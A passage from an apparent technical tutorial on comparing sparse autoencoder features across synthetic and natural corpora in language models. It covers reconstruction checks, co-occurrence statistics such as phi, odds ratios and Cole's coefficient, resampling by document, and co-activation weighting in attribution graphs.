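An SAE's features depend on which concepts its training text contains and how those concepts occur together, so one option is to train it on the synthetic prompts. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) trained some SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations for synthetic indirect-object prompts and others on its activations for natural text from OpenWebText, then tested both kinds on the synthetic prompts.

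In the first test, they replaced the activations of groups of heads in the circuit with the SAE's reconstructions. If the reconstructions contain what the task needs, the logit difference between the two names should stay near its usual value of about 3.3. In the second, they kept only what the SAE had failed to reconstruct and added it to the average activation. If that remainder contains nothing useful, the logit difference should fall as far as it does under mean ablation. Standard SAEs did well on both tests when trained on the prompts and poorly when trained on OpenWebText. Yet many features in the OpenWebText SAEs had clear interpretations in terms of the names and their positions, so interpretable features don't guarantee that an SAE captures what the circuit uses.

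An SAE trained on the synthetic prompts describes the circuit well on those prompts, but nothing in its training teaches it features for other text. Training the SAE on natural text gives broader coverage, but it may then describe the circuit badly on the synthetic prompts, where people understand the circuit best.

Using a separate SAE for each corpus doesn't help, because most of their features don't match. One researcher trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations on different texts and counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. By this measure, 29 percent of features matched between The Pile and another broad training corpus, and 15 percent between OpenWebText and a collection of simple children's stories. Random starting weights explain some of the mismatch, since SAEs trained on the same text from different starting weights matched on 55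 to 83 percent of features, depending on dictionary size. All the SAEs still reconstructed activations on one another's text reasonably well.

Good average reconstruction can also hide the loss of a particular concept. Another group trained two SAEs on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on text from The Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots. The Pile SAE explained 81 percent of the variance in activations on text from The Pile. On the conversations it explained 75 percent, only slightly less than the chat SAE's 81 percent.

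The group then examined the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. They calculated the same difference from each SAE's reconstructions, and the chat SAE's version was much closer to the original. When they rebuilt the direction from a limited number of features, they needed more than 32 from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. One of the three Pile features that contributed most to the direction fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

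They suspected that harmful instructions are so rare in The Pile that giving them a feature would hardly reduce the training error. The choice of text also mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on conversations using the base model, which had not yet had chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on The Pile using the chat model. These results come from one small model and one SAE per combination, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

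Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on the base versions of six larger models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of general text. On average, switching from that text to conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to its chat version added another 2 to 3 percent. The change of text alone therefore reduced the SAEs' quality more than the change of model did. Quality fell very little at either step for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

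The paper is mainly about that second step. Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" to mean a change in when existing features fire after further training. They ran the base and chat versions of the model on identical text and picked out the tokens where the activations clearly differed. Of the features that fired in either version at such a token, only 10 to 50 percent fired in both. This doesn't tell us what a change of corpus would do, because only the weights changed. But it does mean that an SAE can reconstruct two sets of activations fairly well while using mostly different features for each, so similar reconstruction error doesn't show that the features behave alike.

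### When the label fails to transfer

Even with a suitable dictionary, a researcher can pick the wrong feature or describe it too broadly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't. They searched SAEs with about 131,000 features, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions about them. The best features classified other SQuAD examples with about 80 percent accuracy. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, reached about 90 percent.

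They then tried the same features and probe on other kinds of questions. Some were similar to the originals, with short passages and questions about them. Others were yes/no questions, equations that might contain an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous. In the later of the two layers tested, several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on the similar passages and also did well on the age questions, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on the yes/no questions. Combining several features improved results on SQuAD but didn't generally do so on the other datasets.

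In the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the features that the search on SQuAD had selected. The poor transfer of the SQuAD features is therefore not enough to conclude that the SAE has no general feature for answerability, or that the model has no such concept.

"Unanswerable" may also mean different things in different datasets. The unanswerable yes/no questions came from pairing a passage with the question from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can lack an answer. A feature that detects another kind of unanswerable question could fail on them even if its meaning hasn't changed. Similarly, a feature that fires inside quotations in the synthetic corpus might detect direct speech rather than quotation marks, and distinguishing the two requires text that uses quotation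 marks for other purposes.

### Adapting an SAE to new text

If an SAE fits the natural corpus badly, a researcher might want to adjust it instead of training another. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a fast way to do this. Their starting point is that activations tend to be concentrated along a limited number of directions, and that these differ from one kind of text to another. They define the "faithfulness gap" as

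Δ = ‖P_new − P_dec‖

where P_new is the matrix that projects activations onto the main directions of the new text, P_dec does the same for the main directions of the SAE's decoder, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the two sets of directions span the same space. Lim and colleagues prove that, when the main directions of the new text stand out clearly from the rest, the avoidable part of the error from projecting onto the decoder's directions lies between two fixed multiples of Δ².

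The method takes about 2,048 activation vectors from the new text and rotates the decoder's directions toward that text's main directions. It then refits the decoder's directions to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping them close to their rotated positions. This takes half a second for GPT-2 small. On a set of prompts designed to cause hallucinations, replacing GPT-2 small's activations with the SAE's reconstructions changed the model's loss by 0.041 before adaptation and 0.002 after. For Pythia-1.4B, adaptation reduced the change from 0.025 to 0.016.

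Closing the gap is not enough. Lim and colleagues also tested transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For one transcoder, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero, but a score for how far the logit falls when the top features are ablated dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only when they added the refitting.

The method has a more basic limit for comparing features across corpora. It changes only the decoder, so every feature still fires at the same tokens with the same strength, and the false firings and silent tokens in the table above remain. It can change what a feature contributes to the output. Lim and colleagues looked at three transcoder features in a prompt where the next word was "American". Before adaptation, these favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 in total, and afterwards they favoured nationalities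 by 1.39. This is only one prompt, but it fits their warning that preserving a feature's activations doesn't guarantee preserving its meaning or causal effects. If a researcher used the adapted decoder for the natural corpus and the original for the synthetic one, the two versions of feature A might have little in common except their feature number and activations.

### Checks to run first

Before comparing any statistic, a researcher should find out how well the same, unmodified SAE reconstructs activations on each corpus. The usual measure is the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

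U = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the average vector for that corpus, and the sums run over tokens. Templates vary less than web text, which makes the denominator smaller, so the same squared error can give a higher U on the synthetic corpus. Reporting the squared error as well avoids this confusion.

In the refusal result, a drop of about 5 points over all tokens accompanied a much more serious failure on one concept, which is a reason to calculate both figures separately for eligible positions. If the error at those positions is much higher in The Pile than on the templates, A's inactivity in The Pile may be due to a flaw in the SAE, and it would be premature to attribute it to the circuit.

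The other check is to read examples from the whole range of A's activations in both corpora. Top examples are especially unrepresentative. In the BERT study, the most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions supplied 48 percent of the top examples from that corpus. Sorting both corpora into the same activation bands is also better than comparing the strongest tenth of each. The activations of a neuron's top ten sentences overlapped at all in only 38 percent of the comparisons between two corpora, so the strongest examples in each can have very different activations.

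For feature A, the researcher could draw 20 random firings from each band of activation strength in each corpus, mix them, and ask two people to judge whether each token is inside a quotation. The judges may be able to guess which corpus an example came from, but they should not know how strongly A fired. Including some randomly chosen tokens shows how often the label would fit by chance. Firings on hedging would tend to show up as false firings in the weaker bands, which top examples leave out.

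A sample of only A's firings would miss absorption, so the sample also needs eligible positions where A does not fire. If many of these are in code strings, the researcher can list the features that fire there and look for one whose decoder direction overlaps with A's. Ablating that feature would show whether it plays the same role in code that A plays on the templates. If it does, the fair comparison is between firings of A on the templates and firings of either feature in The Pile.

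## Correlation between features in two corpora

If features A and B detect the same things in both corpora, a researcher can test whether the association between them persists, meaning that B still fires more often where A fires. Several statistics measure this association, but they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data because they depend differently on how often each feature fires.

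### Four measures from one set of counts

Suppose the synthetic corpus in the quotation example now has 10,000 tokens, and feature A, which fires inside quotations, fires on 2,000 of them. Feature B, which fires where the model predicts a closing quotation mark, previously fired only at the full stop. Suppose it now also fires weakly wherever a closing mark is fairly likely, which is almost everywhere in short template quotations.

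| Synthetic corpus | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| A silent | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Let n₁₁ be the number of tokens where both fire, n₁₀ the number where only A fires, n₀₁ the number where only B fires, and n₀₀ the number where neither does. The conditional firing rate of B given A is the share of A's firings at which B also fires:

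n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀) = 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.90

B fires at 90 percent of the tokens where A fires. This rate measures how reliably B accompanies A, but it isn't evidence of an association by itself, because a feature that fires at 90 percent of all tokens, regardless of A, would have the same rate. B fires at only 2.5 percent of the tokens where A doesn't fire, so the two features are associated.

The odds ratio compares those two situations. Where A fires, B fires 9 times for every time it stays silent. Where A is silent, B fires about 0.026 times for every time it stays silent. Dividing one by the other gives

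(n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁) = 351

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The phi coefficient uses the same four counts but divides by the row and column totals:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(2,000 × 8,000 × 2,000 × 8,000) = 0.875

Phi is 0 when the features are unrelated and 1 only when they fire at exactly the same tokens. It is a special case of the Pearson correlation, which uses the strength of each activation:

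r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the activations of A and B at token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the corpus. If we replace every activation with 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it doesn't, r becomes phi.

Phi and r can be very different. Suppose A's activation is always 1 when it fires, while B's is 10 at the 400 full stops that end quotations and 1 at its other 1,600 firings. Phi is still 0.875, but r is 0.55, because B's strength varies inside quotations and A's doesn't. This variation is irrelevant if the circuit description is only that A makes B more likely to fire, but phi can't be used to test whether a stronger A produces a stronger B.

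### When B has other triggers

Suppose A fires at 1,000 tokens in a natural corpus of 1,000,000. In the narrow case, B fires almost only where A does. In the broad case, B also fires at thousands of tokens where A doesn't, such as the ends of strings in code.

| Corpus | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Rate of B where A fires | Rate of B where A is silent | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
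| Synthetic | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 | 351 |
| Natural, narrow case | 1,000 | 1,000 | 880 | 0.88 | 0.00012 | 0.880 | about 61,000 |
| Natural, broad case | 1,000 | 20,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.019 | 0.199 | about 462 |

B accompanies A about nine times out of ten in all three corpora, but phi and the odds ratio lead to nearly opposite conclusions about how the association changes. Judged by phi alone, it is unchanged in the narrow case and has mostly disappeared in the broad one. The odds ratio rises about 174-fold in the narrow case and by only a third in the broad case.

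The odds ratio is much higher in the narrow case because B hardly ever fires without A. On tokens where A does not fire, B fires 1 time in 40 on the templates and about 1 time in 8,300 in the narrow case. This is a real change in what B does outside quotations, but it doesn't mean that A has become a better predictor of B.

Phi drops in the broad case because the two features fire at such different rates. If A fires at a share p of tokens and B at a share q, phi can't exceed

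(min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.02, phi would be only 0.221 even if B fired at every one of A's 1,000 tokens, so the observed 0.199 is close to the maximum. For rare features, phi is roughly the square root of the product of the rate of B given A and the rate of A given B. In the broad case, the rate of A given B is only 0.045, which lowers phi.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly one depends on the other. In their example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892 and 1893, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, which looks weak. But most unvaccinated patients also recovered, and given the total numbers of vaccinated and recovered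 patients, phi could not have exceeded 0.28.

They recommend two other measures. One is Yule's Q, which converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 by calculating (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1). The other is Cole's coefficient, which divides the observed excess of joint events by the largest excess that the totals allow. When the association is positive and A is no more common than B, Cole's coefficient is

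C = (rate of B given A − overall rate of B) / (1 − overall rate of B)

For the smallpox data, Q is 0.86 and C is 0.83. For the quotation features, C is 0.875 on the templates, 0.880 in the narrow case and 0.898 in the broad case, which fits the claim that B still accompanies A. Q is above 0.99 in all three. Pohle and colleagues note that Q approaches 1 when both events are equally rare, even if C stays near 0.7. Most SAE features are rare, so Q can show little difference between corpora.

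Phi is still the right choice for some claims. If the circuit description states that A and B mark the same tokens, the broad case refutes it, but C doesn't reveal the mismatch. This kind of agreement mattered when Bricken and colleagues compared a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, with a simple rule for recognizing base64 strings. The Pearson correlation was only 0.38. They thought this was mainly because the rule also matched hexadecimal strings, which had a separate feature. The low correlation was useful because it showed that the rule described the feature poorly, even though the feature was quite specific to base64.

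For the claim that A helps B fire, the most informative figures are how often B fires where A fires and how often it fires where A doesn't. Reporting the four counts as well (both fire, only A, only B, neither) lets readers calculate any other measure.

### No measure is independent of firing rates

No choice of coefficient can entirely remove the effect of firing rates, and a way of generating artificial features shows why. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a large set of such features for testing SAEs. For each feature, it draws a normally distributed number, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the firing rate, and a separate setting controls the correlation between the numbers.

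Suppose the underlying correlation between two features is 0.5. If each fires on half of all tokens, phi is 0.33, the odds ratio is 4 and the conditional firing rate is 0.67. If we keep the underlying correlation at 0.5 but raise the thresholds until each fires on 2 percent of tokens, phi falls to 0.15, the odds ratio rises to about 12 and the conditional firing rate falls to 0.17. Cole's coefficient also falls, because here it equals phi when the two features fire at the same rate.

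Nobody knows whether real features behave like this. If they do, a difference between the templates and The Pile in any of these measures could come from firing rates alone. The activation threshold for counting a feature as firing also changes the firing rates, so it could affect these measures too. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 1, while many others use zero. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

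### Templates that leave nothing to correlate

If a researcher keeps only the tokens inside quotations, A never varies and the phi coefficient becomes zero divided by zero. Software may return an error or a blank, and a researcher who records this as zero will report no association when the association could not be measured.

Near-constant features cause a less obvious problem. Suppose A is silent on just 10 of 10,000 tokens and B fires on 9,000. Even if B is silent on all ten of those tokens, phi is only 0.095. That is the highest value possible at these firing rates, and it depends on only ten tokens. Adding sentences without quotations to the template set would fix this.

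Templates can also create an association that has nothing to do with the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes such a case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 texts. One SAE feature separated the two kinds of text fairly well, ranking a random pair correctly 82 percent of the time, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. A simple classifier trained on the same dataset had learned the same shortcut. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of The Pile, it responded most to punctuation. In the quotation templates, every quotation ends just after a full stop, so a feature for full stops would correlate with B even if it had nothing to do with quotations.

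### How much silence to include

On most tokens in natural text, neither A nor B fires. The number of such tokens depends largely on how the researcher chose the sample, and it affects some measures much more than others.

If we add nine million tokens of text without quotations to the narrow case, the odds ratio grows from about 61,000 to about 611,000. Phi barely changes, because neither feature fired on almost all the tokens already there. But phi is also sensitive to the number of tokens where neither feature fires when there are few of them. If we remove all 7,800 such tokens from the synthetic corpus, phi drops from 0.875 to −0.1 and the odds ratio drops to zero, though A and B still fire together 1,800 times. A researcher could cause this by accident by saving only the tokens where at least one feature fires, to reduce storage.

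Li and colleagues compared several measures that differ in how they treat tokens where features are silent. The simple matching coefficient is the share of tokens at which both features fire or both are silent. It is nearly useless for rare features, because two unrelated features that each fire at one token in a thousand agree at 99.8 percent of tokens. Jaccard similarity ignores tokens where both are silent and divides the number of joint firings by the number of tokens where either feature fires. It is 0.82 on the templates, 0.79 in the narrow case and 0.04 in the broad case, so, like phi, it falls when B has other triggers. Their overlap coefficient divides joint firings by the firing count of the rarer feature, so it equals the rate of B given A in all three examples.

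They used these measures to group features from a Gemma-2-2b SAE that tended to fire together, then checked whether features in the same group also had similar decoder directions. Phi gave the closest match. This supports using phi to find groups of related features, but doesn't show that phi is the best measure of whether one particular feature still fires alongside another on different text.

### Mixing different kinds of text

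Two features may be correlated across a mixed corpus such as The Pile without being correlated within any one kind of text. Suppose a set of chat transcripts has 100,000 tokens. Features A and B each fire on 20,000 of them and overlap on 4,000, as chance would predict, so phi is 0 and the odds ratio is 1. If we add 900,000 tokens of patents in which neither feature fires, phi rises to 0.18 and the odds ratio to 15, only because both features fire in chats and not in patents. The rate of B given A stays at 0.20, but it now looks high because B's overall rate has fallen from 0.20 to 0.02.

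Many pairs of features probably correlate across The Pile simply because they are active on the same type of document. The groups of features that Li and colleagues found there largely matched types of document. When they divided the features into two groups, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English features split roughly into those for scientific papers and those for short messages and dialogue.

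Mixing can also hide an association. In the following invented sample, B fires more often where A fires in novels, and also in Python files:

| Text | Tokens where A fires | B also fires | Tokens where A is silent | B fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 20,000 | 1,200 (6%) | 80,000 | 800 (1%) |
| Python files | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 98,000 | 17,000 (17%) |
| Both | 22,000 | 2,200 (10%) | 178,000 | 17,800 (10%) |

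In the combined sample, B fires on 10 percent of tokens whether or not A fires, so phi is 0. The association disappears because A fires mostly in novels and B fires mostly in Python files. A researcher could easily conclude that the circuit fails on natural text, even though it is present in both the novels and the Python files.

Documents in The Pile are labeled by source, so a researcher can make a separate table for each source. If the association is similar across sources, an average weighted by the number of eligible positions is a reasonable summary. If it differs, as it would if A contributed to B in prose but not in code, a single figure would hide that difference, which is more interesting than the average.

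### Features that fire at different positions

The measures so far compare A and B at the same token, but a circuit may connect features at different tokens. In the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found, a neuron responds to the opening quotation mark, and an attention head uses that response much later to choose the closing mark. Suppose one feature fires only at the opening mark and another only at the quotation's final full stop. In 10,000 tokens with 400 quotations, each fires 400 times but never at the same token as the other, so phi is −0.04. If we compare whole quotations instead, both features fire in every one.

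Bricken and colleagues describe groups of features in which one feature raises the probability of a token, and that token then makes another feature fire at the next step. They don't consider these circuits in the usual sense, because patterns in ordinary text link the features, and the model didn't learn the features in order to use them together. The first feature would still correlate strongly with the feature that fires on the next token.

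Tokenization can also produce such patterns. In one of their SAEs, one feature for base64 strings fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Two digits in a row normally form one token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit token. The two features therefore seldom fire on the same token, but the letter feature often fires right after the digit feature. Both fire somewhere in almost any long base64 string. The same two features could appear negatively or positively correlated, depending on whether a researcher compares the same token, adjacent tokens or whole passages.

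Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the block. This catches connections between distant tokens but discards the order in which the features fired. A block in which feature B fires at token 10 and feature A at token 200 counts as a co-occurrence, even though A fires too late to contribute to B.

It is better to choose which positions to compare based on the proposed circuit. If feature A is supposed to act on feature B at the same token, the researcher compares their activations at that token. If an attention head carries the information from A to B, the researcher compares B's activation at each token where B could fire with A's activation at the earlier token the head is supposed to read. Trying every distance from 0 to 50 tokens and reporting the strongest correlation makes a chance result more likely, unless the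 researcher chooses the distance on one set of documents and measures the correlation on another.

### Splits and near-copies

The choice of dictionary affects correlations even when the dictionary doesn't merge concepts. Suppose a larger SAE splits A into one feature for quotations in news articles and another for quotations in novels. In the narrow case, each new feature fires at 500 tokens, and B fires at 440 of them. The rate of B given either feature is still 0.88, but phi falls from 0.88 to 0.62 because B also fires on the other feature's tokens. If the templates contain only news-style quotations, phi for the news feature might not drop on the templates, and the split would cause the gap between corpora.

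*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) compares SAEs with between 768 and about 98,000 features on GPT-2 small. In one example, a weekday feature in the smallest SAE split into features for individual days in a much larger one. A reader asked whether split features normally fire together or exclude one another. The answer matters here because two features that exclude each other would be negatively correlated, and both would be needed to account for B.

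They also found that, among similar features, those with closer decoder directions tended to fire together more. Two features may therefore correlate because they represent almost the same thing. In a circuit that spans layers, the residual stream carries much of A's signal forward unchanged, so B may partly be a later copy of A. A very high correlation on both corpora could reflect one signal measured twice. Comparing the two decoder directions would show whether it does, if both SAEs are trained on the residual stream.

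### Why a million tokens are not a million observations

The broad and narrow cases each contain 1,000 firings of A, but this count can overstate the evidence because firings from one document are often alike. An author has habits of punctuation, a quotation covers many neighbouring tokens, and some features stay active for long stretches. Bricken and colleagues describe a DNA feature that may miss the first few tokens of a sequence but is the only active feature by the end of a long one. Once that feature is firing, the next token adds little new information.

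Suppose all 1,000 firings in the narrow case come from 20 documents, with 50 in each. In 17 documents B fires every time A does, and in the other 3 it does so only 10 times out of 50. The total is 880, as before. If we treat the tokens as independent, the standard error of the conditional firing rate is 0.01, and the 95 percent interval is 0.86 to 0.90. But the estimate varies mainly with which documents are sampled. The standard error calculated from the 20 documents is 0.064, about six times as large.

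Resampling by document takes this into account:

1. Make a separate table of the four counts for each document.
2. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Add up their tables and calculate the statistic.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

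For these 20 documents, the range is about 0.76 to 1.00. The same procedure works for phi, the odds ratio and correlations between different positions. Pohle and colleagues derive formulas for confidence intervals that can allow for dependence between neighbouring observations, but the formula for Cole's coefficient is complicated because its denominator changes with the sign of the association. Resampling doesn't require a separate formula for each measure.

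Synthetic sentences are not independent either. If a researcher generates 10,000 sentences from 15 templates by changing the names, most of the variety in wording comes from the templates. Resampling individual sentences would show how much the result depends on the names. To estimate how much it might change with a different set of templates, the researcher would resample whole templates. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between corpora, the researcher resamples templates from the synthetic corpus and documents from the training corpus, and subtracts the two results each time.

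Resampling can't add new documents, so if A fires in only three documents, the range will be unreliable. The remedy is to find more documents that contain quotations. Resampling should also treat near-duplicate web pages as one unit, or the range will be too narrow.

### Connections weighted by co-activation

In the methods described so far, researchers start with a circuit and then calculate correlations to check it. In some recent work, researchers use correlations earlier, to decide which connections belong to the circuit.

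Anthropic researchers who developed attribution graphs in 2025 wanted a list of connections between features that would hold across all prompts. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of several MLP layers. They could calculate a virtual weight, Vᵢⱼ, from the weights alone, without any text. It measures how strongly the output of source feature i points toward what target feature j detects.

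Many of the largest virtual weights made no sense, like the "utions" connection in the one-layer transformer, and even features that never fire together can have large ones. One feature that made the model name a game had strong connections to many features with no clear relation to games. The researchers therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave together on a corpus. The simpler version is

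expected residual attribution = E[1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ] × Vᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations, E is the average over the corpus, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target fires and 0 when it doesn't. Because weak activations often have unclear meanings, they preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

target-weighted expected residual attribution = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

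After this weighting, more of the game feature's strongest connections were interpretable, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The price is that the list of connections now depends on the corpus. We can see how much by applying both formulas to A and B, treating A as the source and B as the target and setting every activation to 1 when a feature fires. The virtual weight is the same everywhere, so only its multiplier changes:

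| Corpus | Multiplier, expected residual attribution | Multiplier, target-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Natural, narrow case | 0.00088 | 0.88 |
| Natural, broad case | 0.00090 | 0.045 |

The simpler version shrinks about 200-fold in both natural cases because quotations are much rarer there than in the templates. The target-weighted version corrects for how often B fires, so it hardly changes in the narrow case. In the broad case it shrinks 20-fold, because A is active only 4.5 percent of the time that B fires. A researcher who kept every connection above a fixed cut-off could easily include the link from A to B on the templates and exclude it on The Pile, even though the model's weights are the same and B still fires nine out of ten times that A does.

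The formula is meant to estimate how much A contributes to B on average over B's activity, so finding different connections on two corpora is weak evidence that the model works differently on them. Reporting Vᵢⱼ and the multiplier separately would show which part of the difference comes from the text.

The researchers acknowledged that the weighting not only removed meaningless connections but also ranked some tiny virtual weights among the strongest connections, because their features so often fired together. The formulas also cover only the direct path through the residual stream, which leaves out everything that attention heads move between tokens, and they handle inhibition badly.

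For arithmetic, the same researchers instead ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense without any weighting. But this method also depends on a choice of corpus, here a narrow one. The graph would omit a feature that helps with addition in invoices or word problems but rarely fires on these prompts.

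### What published circuit studies report

A brief search found no published circuit study that tabulates correlations between features on both a synthetic corpus and a training corpus. In the closest result, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified induction heads on synthetic text and then tested them by ablation on OpenWebText. In OLMoE, an open language model, the circuit had four heads. Ablating them reduced how often the model ranked the correct token first at positions where repetition should predict the next token. The drop was 7.5 times as large as from ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and the effect on the correct token's logit was 13.5 times as large. In Pythia-410M, ablating the induction heads found on synthetic text also made predictions worse at such positions.

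*Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that the circuit found on the synthetic batch is the one that performs induction on real text. The comparison with random heads is good evidence that these four heads contribute to induction on real text, but weaker evidence that they are the whole circuit, because other heads could perform induction there without having stood out on the synthetic batch. The ablations also don't show whether the heads are active together in the same way on both kinds of text. The researchers had already run the model on both corpora, so with little extra work they could have shown this in a table of the heads' joint activity on each, with ranges from resampling by document.

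## Firing counts and activation frequencies

A table of joint activity also records how often each feature fires. Researchers can use this count to judge how much evidence supports a correlation, or how often the circuit could affect the model's output.

Suppose feature A fires at only 8 tokens in a million, and B fires at 7 of them. The conditional firing rate is 0.875, almost the same as the 0.88 from 1,000 firings in the narrow case. But with only 8 firings, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.47 to more than 0.99, even if the firings are independent. About 100 independent firings would reduce the margin to 10 percentage points or less. Running the model on a billion tokens would give about 8,000 firings and a precise estimate, but it would not make the circuit more important, because A would still fire at only 8 tokens in a million.

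A feature's importance also depends on how much it affects the loss each time it fires. Suppose ablating a rare feature raises the loss by 2 at one token in 100,000, while ablating a common one raises it by 0.01 at one token in 100. The average loss rises by 0.00002 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. The common feature has five times the average effect, but the rare one may determine the prediction whenever it fires.

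### Frequency per token and per eligible position

Activation frequency is the share of all tokens at which a feature fires. The frequency per eligible position counts only the tokens where the circuit ought to act. For the quotation example, invented counts might look like this:

| | Synthetic corpus | Natural corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Eligible positions (inside quotations) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
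| A fires at eligible positions | 1,960 | 900 |
| A fires elsewhere | 40 | 100 |
| Frequency per token | 20% | 0.1% |
| Frequency per eligible position | 98% | 90% |

The frequency per token falls 200-fold, mostly because of how the researcher wrote the templates. It equals

e × r + (1 − e) × g

where e is the share of tokens that are eligible, r is A's firing rate at those tokens, and g is its firing rate at all others. On the templates, e is 0.2, r is 0.98 and g is 0.005. If we change only e, to the natural corpus's 0.001, the frequency per token drops from 20 percent to 0.6 percent, although A responds to each kind of token exactly as before.

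The frequency per eligible position removes this effect, so it is the fairer comparison. It falls from 98 to 90 percent, and the researcher can look for the reason among the 100 eligible positions where A does not fire. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 eligible positions are in ordinary prose, where A fires at 784, and 200 are in code strings, where it fires at 116. The rate in prose is still 98 percent, so the whole drop comes from code, where the rate is 58 percent.

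The definition of an eligible position can't depend on whether A fires, or the rate would automatically be 100 percent. A rule based on the text avoids this problem but can make mistakes. Bricken and colleagues scored text for how much it looked like DNA by modelling DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. Their rule missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases. The DNA feature correctly fired on these sequences, so the rule would wrongly count those firings as errors by the feature.

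### Precision, recall and base rates

The frequency per eligible position is also A's recall, the share of true cases at which it fires. Precision is the share of its firings that are true cases. Recall can stay the same between corpora while precision falls sharply, because precision depends on how common the true cases are.

Suppose a feature fires at 95 percent of true cases and at 1 percent of all other tokens:

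| In 1,000,000 tokens | Half are true cases | One in a thousand is a true case |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Firings at true cases | 475,000 | 950 |
| Firings elsewhere | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 8.7% |

On ordinary text, more than nine in ten of this feature's firings would be unrelated to the concept, even though it would look like an almost perfect detector on a balanced set of prompts. This would be evidence against the claim that detecting the concept is the feature's main role. The feature could still contribute to the circuit when the concept is present, since it fires in 95 percent of those cases.

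A feature for a rare concept can have high precision only if it very rarely fires on other tokens. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens that Bricken and colleagues used, but it accounts for 81 percent of the tokens at which their Arabic-script feature fires. The feature can therefore fire at no more than about 3 in 10,000 of the other tokens. Its precision rises with activation strength, from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation exceeds 5. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. Recall was less impressive. In a set of random examples, the feature missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic-script feature fired at each of them.

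### Which scores reveal a wrong label

A bad label can also easily score well on precision or recall. The label "text" gives every feature perfect precision, because every firing occurs in text. The label "inside a quotation from the guard" could give A almost perfect recall, even though A also fires in everyone else's quotations.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked whether 18 scores could detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They used neurons and linear probes from vision and language models, each with a label that fitted it well. In one test they made the label too narrow by removing half of its positive cases at random, and in the other they made it too broad by adding as many false cases as there were true ones. A score passed only if it fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of the units in both tests, including in simulations with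 ideal neurons.

The reason most scores failed is easiest to see with a feature that fires at one token in a thousand and has a perfect label:

| Score | Perfect label | Half the true cases removed | As many false cases added |
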